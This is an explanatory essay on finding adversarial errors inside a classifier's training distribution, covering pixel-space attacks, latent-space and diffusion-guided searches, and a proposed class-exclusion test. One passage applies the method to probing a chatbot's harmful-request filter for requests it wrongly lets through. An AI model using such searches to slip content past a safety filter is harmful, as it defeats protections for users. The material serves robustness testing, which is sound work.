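# Testing classifiers for adversarial errors inside their own training distribution

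## What counts as an error inside the training distribution

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one class from a fixed list. Engineers usually build one by collecting examples with known labels and adjusting the program's internal numbers, its parameters, until its answers match the labels. The examples come from a source in which some kinds of input are common and others almost never appear. The training distribution describes how likely each input is to come from that source. To find out how well the training worked, engineers draw new examples from the same source and measure the fraction that the classifier gets wrong, called the test error.

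A classifier with a very low test error can still fail badly when someone searches for its mistakes. The best-known failures are adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough for the classifier to put them in the wrong class. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay, explains how to make one. In training, a loss function measures how far an output is from the right answer, and the gradient of the loss shows how to adjust each parameter to reduce it. An attacker instead computes the gradient with respect to an image's pixels to find which to brighten and which to darken to increase the loss. A pixel-space attack takes many small steps of this kind while staying within a fixed distance of the original image.

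Such attacks still work. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined a standard network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 94.78% of the ordinary test images correctly, but 0% once an attacker could shift every colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. Networks trained to withstand the attack do much better, though one of the stronger ones in the study reached only 71.07%.

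However, a pixel-space attack can move an image outside the training distribution. A defender of the classifier can then argue that the network learned from photographs without computed noise, but this argument does not apply to a mistake on an input from the training distribution. Whether accurate classifiers make such mistakes is therefore a separate question from whether they withstand pixel-space attacks, and it needs more careful definitions.

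### Average error and worst-case error

Test error is an average that weights each mistake by how often its input turns up, so a mistake on an input that turns up once in a billion draws hardly counts. Worst-case error concerns any mistake a search can find, however rare the input.

A classifier can learn the wrong rule and still have a very low error rate. Suppose the inputs are strings of 21 bits, all equally likely. The true rule is "yes" if bits 1 to 20 are all 1, but the classifier has learned "yes" if bits 1 to 19 and bit 21 are all 1. The two rules disagree only when the first 19 bits are all 1 and the last two differ. That happens in only two of the 2,097,152 possible strings, so the error rate is just under one in a million, and a test on ten thousand random strings will find no errors about 99 times in 100.

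To turn a given string into one of the two mistakes, an adversary must flip every 0 among the first 19 bits, plus one of the last two bits if they agree. For a random string, the number of flips needed follows the same distribution as the number of heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin. Five flips are enough for about 2% of strings and ten for about 59%. Twenty are enough for every string, so the worst-case error against an adversary with twenty flips is 100%, even though the average error is practically zero.

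The example belongs to a family of rules that Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, analysed in general. Write h(x) for the classifier's answer on input x and c(x) for the true answer. Their measure of adversarial risk is

Risk(r) = the probability, over a random input x, that some x′ within distance r of x has h(x′) ≠ c(x′).

At r = 0, this is ordinary test error. As r grows, it becomes a worst-case measure, and in the bit-string example it rises from 0.000001 to 1.

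*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) trained networks to tell two concentric spheres apart. It describes the same contrast using the error set E, which contains all the inputs in the distribution that the classifier gets wrong. The probability that a random input falls in E is μ(E), and the average distance from a random input to the nearest member of E is d(E). Both can be tiny at once, which is what surprises people about adversarial examples. This happens because training lowers the average loss, and a mistake with a probability of one in a million contributes only about a millionth of it, so there is little pressure to remove the last errors, wherever they lie.

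### Which inputs the distribution contains

Membership was trivial to check for bit strings, since every string of 21 bits was a possible input, but it is harder to check for images. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that it can produce, however rarely, and most arrangements of pixels are far from the support of any collection of photographs. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) gives the usual picture, in which each pixel value is a coordinate and every possible image is a point in a very high-dimensional cube. Nearly all the points look like noise. The ones that look like faces lie on a thin surface inside the cube, and moving along the surface changes the expression or the pose. This surface is called the data manifold, though the same work warns that the field uses "manifold" loosely. The manifold has far fewer dimensions than the cube. Salvatore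 and colleagues estimate that the natural images of one CIFAR-10 class vary in roughly 20 independent directions, although each image has 3,072 pixel values.

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) assume, for their formal treatment in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, that the support of each class is such a surface. An input is then inside the distribution if it lies on the surface and outside it otherwise. Real images are harder to judge. Kindermans and Staats (2022) point out in *When adversarial examples are excusable* that different lenses corrupt images in different ways and that compression adds artefacts, so nobody can say with certainty whether a particular disturbance takes a photograph outside the distribution.

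The question is more tractable with a generator, a program or trained model that turns a list of numbers, the latent vector, into an input such as an image. A search over latent vectors can only find inputs the generator can produce, but this is a very weak condition. Latent vectors usually come from a Gaussian distribution, which has unlimited support, meaning it gives every vector some positive density, even one with entries in the thousands. Any garbage the generator makes from such vectors is therefore, strictly speaking, in the support.

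The remedy is to ask where samples fall. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of a thousand tosses is all heads, yet nobody will ever see it. Almost every run has between 870 and 930 heads, because so many sequences have counts in that range. The typical set is the region that holds nearly all the samples. It excludes the rarest outcomes and, less obviously, the most probable ones.

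Gaussian vectors behave in the same way. Suppose a latent vector has 512 entries, each drawn independently from the standard bell curve. Its length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) falls between about 20.5 and 24.7 in nearly all draws, and is 30 or more less than once in 10²¹ draws. The point of highest density is the vector of all zeros, yet lengths under 10 are far rarer than lengths over 30. A search that maximises density would therefore end up in a region where samples almost never fall. One commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* made the same point about image generation, noting that without added noise, one ends up with the highest-probability outcome, which is out of distribution. Li and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they proposed rejecting inputs to which a generative model gives too low a probability. A footnote suggests a second threshold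 for inputs whose probability is too high.

In practice, researchers use cruder limits. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, searched the ten-dimensional latent spaces of learned generators and restricted each coordinate to between −2 and 2. About 63% of Gaussian draws fall within that limit, so it is reasonable, if a little strict. In 512 dimensions the same limit would be far too strict, because only about four draws in a hundred billion would pass. The limit has to suit the dimension, so readers of any latent-space search should check which limit it used.

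### Byrnes's example

Even a good limit on typicality doesn't account for whether a classifier could have learned to avoid an error from its training data. In the bit-string example, all strings are equally probable, so no probability threshold could exclude only the two mistakes. Yet these mistakes are somewhat excusable, because a training set of ten thousand random strings would most likely contain neither string, and nothing else in the distribution distinguishes the two rules.

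In the comments on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave an example in which it is unclear whether an input is out of distribution. His distribution D consists of plays of a video game, each with its reward. Plays with a reward above 7 make up one part in 10¹⁰⁰ of D, which is easily possible if the player presses buttons at random for twenty minutes and must beat a mini-boss to score. If a learner tries to learn D from a million sampled plays, all of them will almost certainly have a reward of 7 or less. Byrnes wrote that a play with a reward of 30 is arguably in distribution, since the procedure was set up to learn D and D contains that play, but also arguably out of distribution, since all the training plays came from the low-reward part of D, which does not contain it.

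Another commenter pointed out that during training, an exponentially small slice of the distribution has an exponentially small effect on the loss, so a low loss gives almost no information about how the classifier performs on that slice.

A density limit does not solve the puzzle. If buttons are pressed at random, a winning sequence of presses is exactly as probable as any particular losing one. Winning play is rare only as a kind, and kinds depend on how one groups the sequences. Kindermans and Staats make a similar complaint, that "out-of-distribution" applies poorly to individual images. It seems best to distinguish two senses of "inside the distribution". An input can lie inside the distribution as someone has defined it, for instance by specifying a generator and a limit on its latent vectors. It can also be of a kind that a training set of realistic size would have included. A mistake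 on an input of the first sort is a real error, but it is much stronger evidence against the training method if the input is also of the second sort.

### Wrong by which standard

The literature disagrees on what counts as an "error". Suppose an adversary changes an input x into x′. Diochnos and colleagues found three different tests of success in use, each comparing the classifier's new answer, h(x′), with something different.

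| Definition | The adversary succeeds if | Risk for a classifier that is always right |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x): the answer has changed | can be high |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x): the answer differs from the original's true label | can be high |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′): the answer is wrong for the new input | zero |

The last column is the most revealing. If someone alters a handwritten 5 until it is a 6, and the classifier answers "6", the answer is right. But it has changed, and it differs from the original's label, so the attack succeeds under both of the first two definitions. The same problem arises with bit strings. For a classifier that has learned a 20-bit "all ones" rule perfectly, the average number of flips needed to change its answer is almost exactly 10, which looks like a measure of fragility. Yet the classifier never makes a mistake,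 so the average number of flips needed to cause one is infinite.

The three definitions coincide when the classifier labels x correctly and x′ has the same true label as x. Both conditions usually hold for faint changes to photographs, which is why Salvatore and colleagues, like most people who study pixel-space attacks, can define success by the label of the original image. In a search through latent space, the second condition isn't guaranteed, because even a short step may change the true label.

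Researchers have used different methods to account for changes that alter an input's true label. Stutz and colleagues require the original label to remain the most probable true label of the new input, which rules out a 5 that has become a 6. Kindermans and Staats generate curves whose true label, whether the curve crosses itself, can be computed by a program, and they recompute it after every change.

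Only the error-region definition suits a search of the whole distribution, because its condition, h(x′) ≠ c(x′), does not involve x. It therefore needs no starting image and no notion of a small change. An in-distribution adversarial example is then an input that a search finds within the training distribution and for which the classifier's output differs from the input's own true label. Applying this definition requires knowing the true label of an input that did not exist until the search produced it.

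### The off-manifold hypothesis

Such searches test the hypothesis that adversarial examples fool classifiers because they leave the data manifold, the thin surface where the training data lie. On this view, called the off-manifold hypothesis, a network has learned how to classify inputs on that surface, but its behaviour a short distance away is arbitrary.

Papers disagree about where the manifold explanation came from. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) traces it to the 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues that first reported adversarial examples in deep networks. Stutz and colleagues read that paper as proposing a different explanation, rare pockets of error, which the manifold explanation later displaced. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) credits a 2018 geometric argument by Marc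 Khoury and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the experiments of Stutz and colleagues. The manifold explanation is still used, including in defences such as *GeoDetect* (2026), which relies on it to detect attacks on models that match images with text.

Two claims share the same name but need different evidence. The weaker claim is that pixel-space attacks usually end up off the manifold, which could be true even if the manifold were full of errors that nobody had looked for. The stronger claim is that leaving the manifold causes the mistakes. Kindermans and Staats point out that, if so, mistakes on the manifold should be hard to find. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* disputes this because its approximately on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones. But "approximately" matters a good deal, since the stronger claim allows for mistakes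 on images slightly off the manifold.

Salvatore and colleagues offer a different explanation, which leaves the stronger claim open. They find that the region a standard network confidently assigns to a single class extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of pixel space, so every image lies close to every class's region. This explains why pixel-space attacks succeed, but such a region can still miss, or barely touch, the 20-dimensional surface on which the photographs of other classes lie.

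## How to test a classifier with a generator that lacks one class

A search for mistakes inside the training distribution may try millions of unlabelled inputs, far too many for people to check. The class-exclusion test avoids this problem by leaving one class out of the generator. If a generator of handwritten digits cannot produce a 7, a classifier must be wrong whenever it labels one of the generator's images "7", so a program can count these mistakes without having the correct labels.

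Write f for the classifier, G for the generator, z for a latent vector and c for the excluded class (c is now a class, and no longer the function that gives the true answer). The test has four steps:

1. Train f on examples of every class, including c.
2. Build G so that it produces every class except c.
3. Search for latent vectors z, within a limit that keeps them typical, for which f(G(z)) = c.
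4. Look at the hits, which are the outputs that f assigned to c.

The tester doesn't have to label the generator's outputs. An output belongs to the error region if f's answer for it is wrong, so the tester need not know whether a supposed 7 is really a 1 or a 4. People still have to look at the hits, because the generator may produce members of c even though its builder removed them from the training data (a failure called leakage), or it may produce something that isn't a digit at all. But there should be far fewer hits than candidates.

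### False alarms and misses

A run of the test finds only false alarms for c. If c is 7, the run does not count a 3 that f mistakes for an 8, because f did not answer "7", and it cannot include a 7 that f mistakes for a 1, because G generates no 7s. With ten classes there are 90 possible confusions (ten true labels, each with nine wrong answers), and one run covers nine of them.

Still, every mistake is a false positive for the class the classifier chose. Ten runs, each leaving out a different class, would cover all 90 possible confusions. This could require training ten generators, unless the tester can choose which classes a single generator produces.

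The mirror test uses a generator of c alone and searches for outputs that f assigns to any other class. Every output should be a 7, so any other answer counts as a miss. This version depends more on the quality of the generator. If G produces a meaningless squiggle, an answer other than "7" may not be a mistake, since the squiggle isn't a 7. In the class-exclusion test, answering "7" for the same squiggle would still be wrong, though the squiggle may not belong to the distribution.

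The mirror test is the main one for a safety filter. Suppose the filter sorts requests to a chatbot into "harmful" and "harmless" and blocks the harmful ones. The dangerous mistake is letting a harmful request through, and only a generator of harmful requests can produce an example. Leaving "harmful" out of the generator would instead reveal harmless requests that the filter blocks, which is usually a less serious mistake. With only two classes, the mirror test for "harmful" is the same as a class-exclusion test that leaves out "harmless".

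### Three ways to leave a class out

The most obvious arrangement is to train f on real images of every class, and G on the same images with c removed. This tests the sort of classifier that people actually use. But G only approximates the real images, and a hit may contain a faint texture that no camera or scanner produces. So even a hit that looks ordinary may lie outside f's training distribution. If the texture misled f, a defender of the classifier can excuse the error on that ground, as with a pixel-space attack.

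A tester can remove this doubt by training f on the generator's own output. The tester trains a generator on all the classes, trains f on its labelled outputs, and then switches off class c. If the generator takes a class label as an input alongside z, this only means never giving it the label c. The remaining outputs could all have appeared in f's training set, in the same relative proportions, so a hit within the limit on z is certain to lie in f's training distribution. Its true label is less certain, because a generator may draw something like a 7 when given the label 1.

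Excluding a class is harder if the generator takes no label. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) steers a generator of all ten CIFAR-10 classes away from the outputs of a second generator, trained only on the unwanted class. Steering changes the distribution, so the images are no longer certain to belong to the original one, because the steered generator may often produce images that the original hardly ever produced.

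*Specificity-Aware Diffusion Steering via Variance-Reduced Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses this kind of steering in an experiment close to the class-exclusion test, though it samples at random instead of searching. It removes either planes or cars from a CIFAR-10 generator, draws 10,240 images, and uses a separate classifier to measure the percentage labeled as the removed class. The paper calls this percentage "Wrong%" and, assuming that the classifier is right, uses it to measure how badly the removal failed. A class-exclusion test would instead treat it as the classifier's error rate, which assumes that the removal worked. Somebody has to look at the images to tell which assumption holds, because the percentage alone doesn't show this.

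The remaining arrangement replaces the learned generator with a hand-written program. A program might draw digits from a list of numbers for the position, slant and thickness of each stroke, and the tester would delete the routine that draws a 7. If f was trained on the program's output, a hit is certain to lie in f's training distribution. The true label is also certain, provided the routine for one digit can't draw another (a 1 with a long enough stroke at the top is a 7). Kindermans and Staats's self-crossing curves come from a program of this kind. But a mistake on a simple drawing is weak evidence of how the same kind of classifier would handle photographs.

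### Searching the latent space

The simplest method is to draw latent vectors at random and classify the generator's outputs with f. Almost all of the draws are typical, and the share of outputs that f assigns to the missing class estimates how common these mistakes are. However, random sampling will rarely find a mistake that occurs once in a billion draws.

Gradient ascent looks for such mistakes more directly. If f and G are both neural networks, the tester can compute how a small change to each entry of z would change the probability that f gives to class c. Writing that probability as p(c | G(z)), each step is

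z ← z + η ∇ log p(c | G(z)),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to z and η is a small step size. After each step, the tester pulls z back inside the limit if it has strayed. This resembles a pixel-space attack, except that the search adjusts the latent vector and G turns every adjustment into a new image. The search can get stuck at a vector from which no small step helps, so it is worth running it from many random starting points.

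Evolution strategies do not need gradients. The tester draws a cloud of vectors around a starting point, passes them through G and f, moves the centre of the cloud towards those with the highest scores for c, and repeats. A popular version, covariance matrix adaptation, also stretches the cloud along directions that have raised the score. These methods suit hand-written programs, which often have no usable gradient, and classifiers that the tester can only query. But they need many queries, especially when z has many entries.

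Diffusion models, which now produce much of the best image generation, allow another kind of search. A diffusion model starts from an image of pure noise and removes the noise over many steps, usually adding a little fresh noise at each. In classifier guidance, a classifier nudges every step towards images that it would assign to a chosen class. As Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues, in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, explain, the model proposes an average μ for the next, slightly cleaner image, and guidance replaces it with

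μ + sσ²g,

where g is the gradient of the classifier's log-probability for the chosen class, σ² is the variance of the fresh noise, and s sets the strength of the guidance.

Most classifiers have been trained only on clean images, so they are poor at guiding a diffusion model. Vaeth and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise an attribute of faces, then added noise to the images in 400 steps, as is done when training a diffusion model. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance before step 100, and its gradients pointed in very different directions at neighbouring steps. Giving it a one-step estimate of the finished image instead of the noisy image restored much of its accuracy and made the gradients steadier. Averaging the gradients over many steps helped further.

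People who generate images often solve the problem by using a different classifier. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, point out that ordinary training barely constrains a classifier's gradients, which can change arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy. They trained a classifier on images with both random noise and adversarial changes, and human raters preferred the images it helped generate. A tester running a class-exclusion test may use such a substitute to steer the generator, but must then run f on the finished images and count only f's predictions, since the test measures only f's mistakes.

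The main complaint about classifier guidance is that it can be interpreted as a gradient-based attack on the classifier. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) presents an alternative that avoids this by using no classifier gradients. That is an advantage for someone who wants good pictures, but a tester wants the attack. *AdvDiff* (2023) uses guidance in diffusion models to make adversarial examples.

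### The limit on the latent vector

Every search method except random sampling will drift towards extreme latent vectors if those score better, so the limit on z matters as much as the method. For Gaussian vectors, limiting the length isn't enough, so a careful tester would also check the spread of the entries. A 128-entry vector with one entry of 11.3 and 127 zeros has a typical length, yet no ordinary draw looks like that, because fewer than one vector in a thousand has even a single entry beyond 4.5 in either direction.

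Even the best check on z cannot guarantee a sensible output. *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models* (2019) describes attacks that search for latent vectors that a defender cannot distinguish from ordinary random draws, but that make the generator produce something outside its intended subject matter. Its examples include an attack on a generator trained on CIFAR-10. A typical z is therefore necessary but not sufficient, which is another reason to inspect the hits.

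Guidance needs a limit too, and a little algebra shows where to put it. Without guidance, a diffusion model's next image is μ + σε, where ε is fresh Gaussian noise. With guidance, it is

μ + sσ²g + σε = μ + σ(ε + sσg).

So a guided image is one that the unguided model would have produced if the noise had been ε + sσg. That noise is plausible if the nudges sσg are small, but large nudges make it implausible, like a latent vector of absurd length. *What does guidance do?* (2024) looked at the effect on real images, using a diffusion model and a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Weak guidance often failed to produce the chosen class. The best results seemed to come at a strength of 5, the largest value that did not push samples off the distribution's support. Above that, the images developed visual oddities. A tester would have to find the right strength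 again for any other pair of model and classifier.

### A worked example with digits

In this invented example, a classifier f is trained on scans of all ten digits, and a generator G produces images of every digit except 7 from a latent vector with 128 entries. The tester samples a million random latent vectors, and f classifies none of the resulting images as a 7.

Let p be the hit rate, the probability that a random output is a hit. The chance of seeing no hits in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5%:

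(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If a million draws produce no hits, the hit rate is below about 3 in a million at 95% confidence, meaning that a higher rate would have produced at least one hit more than 95% of the time. If 10,240 images, the number used in the CIFAR-10 experiment on planes and cars, produce no hits, the rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

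Next, the tester runs gradient ascent from a thousand random starting points and finds two hits. This is consistent with the first result. If the mistakes have a combined probability of one in a billion, a million random draws will miss them 99.9% of the time, but gradient ascent can still find them if f's score for "7" rises gradually as z approaches them. Ruling out a hit rate above one in a billion by random sampling would take three billion draws without a hit.

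One of the two latent vectors has length 20. A vector with 128 entries typically has a length of about 11.3 (the square root of 128), and about 999 draws in 1,000 fall between 9 and 13.7. A length of 20 or more comes up less than once in 10²⁷ draws, so this hit does not count, even though G produced it.

The other vector has length 11.6 and unremarkable entries, and the generator turns it into a plain 1 with a slight bend at the top. If everyone who sees the image reads it as a 1, the tester has found a real classifier error. If half of them read it as a 7, the image is ambiguous and shouldn't count as an error.

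If gradient ascent had instead found nothing after a million steps, the 3/n rule would not apply, because search steps are not independent draws from G's distribution.

### Comparison with other attacks

Pixel-space attacks search near a real image. Out-of-distribution attacks drop that restriction. For example, they may adjust random pixels until the classifier outputs "7", which tends to produce an image that looks like television static. The class-exclusion test differs from both in which images the search can produce, where the true label comes from, and what a success shows.

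| | Pixel-space attack | Out-of-distribution attack | Class-exclusion test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint on the search | A small distance from a real image | None, or only that the input be unlike the training data | Outputs of G from typical latent vectors |
| Source of the label | The original image, assuming that a small change preserves its class | Usually no class fits | G's inability to produce c, confirmed by inspection |
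| What success shows | The answer is unstable near a real image | The classifier assigns a class to something unlike its training data | The classifier is wrong about an input from its own distribution, if G matches that distribution |

The success rates are not comparable either. When a pixel-space attack succeeds on every test image, every image has a mistake close to it. A class-exclusion test can succeed by finding a single misclassified input, perhaps far from anything else in the distribution. That input refutes the claim that the distribution contains no such mistakes, but we can infer very little from it about how many there are.

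### The faces proposal

The nearest thing to a published proposal for this test is a comment on Katja Grace's essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which lists what she saw as gaps in the basic argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence. Some people worry that human values are fragile, so that an AI that learned them with one part missing would do terrible things. Grace replied that human faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks wrong, but programs that learn to generate faces do not make that sort of error. Readers took up this analogy when the essay appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum, in October 2022.

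Critics objected that generating typical faces is much easier than judging faces reliably under attack. A classifier that works well on ordinary images may still give its highest score to a monstrous one, and one critic asked to see a maximally facelike image that looked human. A defender of the analogy answered that setting all of a face generator's latent numbers to zero, the point of highest density, gives a perfectly normal face. This is a fair point about generators, and it shows that an atypical latent vector like this one need not produce a broken image. But it does not address the critics' worry, because no classifier was under attack.

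The defender also pointed to diffusion models, in which guidance combines a classifier with a model of what images are like. One of the critics agreed that this keeps the images realistic, but thought it works because faces are common among images, so the search never has to reach unusual ones. The critic predicted that if someone trained a diffusion model on all images except those containing faces, then used a classifier to guide it towards faces, it would be "really fiddly or impossible" to get good faces that were not weird and nightmarish.

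This is almost exactly a class-exclusion test with "face" as class c, but the critic asked about the quality of the faces, whereas a tester wants to find the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier reports faces, there are three possible explanations, with very different implications.

The images may actually show faces, in which case the classifier is right and the generator has produced the class it was meant to lack. *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations* (Deschenaux, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2024) showed that diffusion models trained only on faces that were clearly smiling or clearly not can generate slight smiles with a new sampling procedure. This is weak evidence that guidance could recover a whole missing class, because a slight smile lies between two things the model had seen, whereas a face does not lie between a car and a tree.

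The images may instead be broken, for example with something like eyes in a mass of melted texture. The critic predicted this, and it would support the point about judges under pressure. It would not be an error inside the training distribution, which contained no such images. A tester who gets only images like these should suspect that the guidance was too strong and try again with less.

Finally, the images may be ordinary non-faces, such as a clear photograph of a wall socket that the classifier labels a face with high confidence. Only these would be in-distribution adversarial examples. The prediction does not rule them out, since guidance could fail to produce one decent face and still produce a socket that the classifier mislabels.

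Nobody appears to have published results from the faces experiment or the exact class-exclusion test. The closest experiment is a preliminary demonstration in *GUIDE* (Cywiński, Deja and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a different problem, stopping a classifier from forgetting old classes as it learns new ones. *GUIDE* paired a diffusion model trained on only two ImageNet classes, goldfish and tiger sharks, with a classifier trained on all of ImageNet, then guided the diffusion model towards classes missing from its training data.

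They report that every output was still a goldfish or a shark, though with features borrowed from the unseen class. Guidance towards "baguette" made the fish oblong, and guidance towards other classes put hay or snow in the background. So the generator didn't produce the unseen class, and its images didn't degrade at the guidance strength they used. A class-exclusion test is meant to find plain, correctly drawn members of other classes like these.

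Unlike the test, the demonstration by Cywiński and colleagues guided each image towards goldfish or tiger shark at the same time, and as strongly, as towards the unseen class. This extra guidance helped keep the images recognisable as fish, but it also worked against any mistake by the classifier. A tester would drop it and keep the images recognisable by limiting the latent noise instead.

Their main method drops the pull from the classifier and instead tells the generator directly which old class to draw. The guided images were closer to the border between classes. The classifier's confidence averaged about 62% on them, against 90% on unguided images, and a single small pixel-space step changed its answer 73% of the time, against 55%. This suggests that guidance can move a generator's outputs towards a classifier's mistakes while keeping them in their original class. But the answers changed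 only after the pixel-space step, which may have taken the images out of the distribution. For the fish, Cywiński and colleagues do not report how often the classifier answered with the unseen class, the hit rate a class-exclusion test would measure.

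## What theory predicts about rare errors in high dimensions

In a space with many dimensions, a set of inputs can have a tiny probability and still lie close to almost every other input. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. If a classifier's errors form such a set, then almost every input has an error nearby, even if the classifier is very accurate on average. This argument holds only if the classifier makes some errors and the inputs are spread fairly evenly over many dimensions, which images may not be.

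The squared coordinates of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n and each coordinate is typically about 1/√n away from zero. In 500 dimensions that is 0.045. If we call any direction north, the point's height above the equator behaves like one of its coordinates, so nearly the whole surface lies in a thin band around the equator. A polar cap covering 1% of the surface must extend almost to this band, which puts it close to nearly all the rest of the surface.

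### The bound for spheres

Gilmer and colleagues made this precise for their task of telling two concentric spheres apart. Write p for the classifier's accuracy on the inner sphere, which has radius 1, and Φ(t) for the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve is below t. Φ⁻¹ is the reverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33 because 99% of draws are below 2.33. Their Theorem 5.1 bounds d(E), the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. If p is at least one half,

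d(E) ≤ O(Φ⁻¹(p)/√n),

where O means "at most a constant times".

The theorem holds for any classifier because it rests on an isoperimetric inequality, which limits how far a set of errors with a fixed total probability can be from the other points on a sphere. Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman proved in 1977 that the farthest such set is a cap. The errors of any real classifier are therefore at least as close, on average, as a cap of the same probability. In high dimensions, a random point's height above the equator nearly follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n, so a cap with probability 1 − p starts at a height of about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. Since random points lie near the equator, their average distance to the cap is roughly that height.

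With 500 dimensions and a 1% error rate, the distance is about 2.33/22.4, or 0.10. With one error in ten million, it is only about 0.23. For comparison, two random points on this sphere are typically 1.41 apart, and when Gilmer and colleagues drew 10,000 points, the closest pair was 1.25 apart.

Greater accuracy increases the average distance to an error only very slowly. Doubling it from 0.10 to 0.20 would require reducing the error rate from 1% to about 1.6 in a million. Adding dimensions shortens the distance, and a 1% error rate in 50,000 dimensions puts it at about 0.01. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained on the spheres came close to the bound, so it isn't just a worst case. But the bound is uninformative for a classifier with no errors, because Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite.

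### Hits in latent space

Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, but the latent vectors of most generators are Gaussian by design. A similar result, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, therefore applies to the class-exclusion test without any assumption about images. Let A be a set of latent vectors with probability Φ(a). The probability that a random latent vector lies within distance η of A is then at least

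Φ(a + η).

The set that stays farthest from everything else is a half-space, meaning all the vectors on one side of a flat boundary.

For the test, let A contain every latent vector that produces a hit. If hits have a probability of one in a million, a is −4.75. Setting η to 4.75 gives Φ(0), which is one half, so at least half of all latent vectors lie within 4.75 of a hit. This is true in any number of dimensions. The same calculation gives distances for other hit rates:

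| Hit rate | Half of all latent vectors are within | 99% are within |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 4.65 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 7.08 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 8.32 |
| 1 in a trillion | 7.03 | 9.36 |

Whether 4.75 is a short distance depends on the dimension. Two random latent vectors are typically 16 apart in 128 dimensions and 32 apart in 512. So for at least half of all starting points, the nearest error is at most about 30% as far away as another random vector in 128 dimensions, and about 15% in 512.

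However, a random step of that length barely helps. Suppose the hits are all the vectors whose first entry exceeds 4.75. With 512 entries, a step of length 4.75 in a random direction typically changes the first entry by only about 0.2, so the chance of landing on a hit rises from 1 in a million to about 1.6 in a million. Gradient ascent may do far better, but the inequality only guarantees that a hit is nearby and doesn't provide a way to find it.

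In the digits example, the limit on the length of latent vectors excludes about one draw in a thousand, so hits with a probability of one in a million could all lie among the excluded vectors. The tester should therefore apply the inequality only to hits within the limit. Even then, the hit rate is an assumption, because a million draws without a hit are also compatible with a rate of zero.

### From latent distance to image distance

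A short distance between latent vectors doesn't guarantee that their images look alike. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) links the two distances through the smoothness of the generator. In the simplest case, moving a latent vector by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt, where L is the generator's Lipschitz constant. If half of the latent vectors lie within 4.75 of one whose image is misclassified, then half of the generator's images lie within 4.75L of a misclassified image that the generator can also produce.

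Their main theorem concerns changes of answer, which need not be mistakes. Let r_in be the distance from a generated image to the nearest generated image that receives a different answer. If the classifier assigns no class to more than half of the distribution, then

P(r_in ≤ η) ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2).

For η = 2L, the right-hand side is about 83%. But the theorem uses the prediction-change definition, so it holds even for a classifier that is always right, and therefore it does not show that errors exist. Applying the inequality only to the hits avoids this problem, provided there is no leakage.

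Fawzi and colleagues also compared r_in with r_unc, the distance to the nearest input of any kind that receives a different answer. r_unc can't be larger than r_in, because it allows more inputs, but they showed that it doesn't have to be much smaller. Any classifier f can be modified to replace each input with the nearest image the generator can produce and then give f's answer for that image. The modified classifier gives the same answers as f on everything the generator produces. If an attacker moves a generated image by r, the nearest generated image to the result is at most r away, and therefore at most 2r from the original. The answer can change only if 2r is at least r_in, so the modified classifier withstands any change smaller than half of r_in.

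Fawzi and colleagues tested networks from around 2018 on CIFAR-10, using a generator with 100 latent entries, and found them far more fragile than their theory requires. The theory implied that, for at least a quarter of the images, a change of at most 10% of an image's typical length would be enough to change the class. In an accurate network without special training, a quarter of the images changed class within 0.59% of that length when the altered images had to stay within the generator's range, and within 0.02% without that restriction. For a network trained to withstand attacks, the figures were 0.83% and 0.20%. Restricting the attacker to generated images therefore increased the distance needed about 30 times for the first network, but only about four times for the second.

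A single smooth generator is a poor model of separate classes, because it has to pass through something between a cat and a dog. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, instead gave each class its own generator. This is the closest published theory to the class-exclusion test, since a tester could simply switch one of the generators off. Let pᵢ be the proportion of images from class i, eᵢ the classifier's error rate on them, and Lᵢ the Lipschitz constant of that class's generator. Suppose an attacker may move an image by up to ε, but only to another image that the same generator can produce. The attacker then finds an error for a proportion of images that is at least

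Σ pᵢ Φ(Φ⁻¹(eᵢ) + ε/Lᵢ),

minus a small allowance for places where the generator is less smooth. In a class-exclusion test, eᵢ would be the proportion of class i that the classifier assigns to c, and the sum would leave out c itself.

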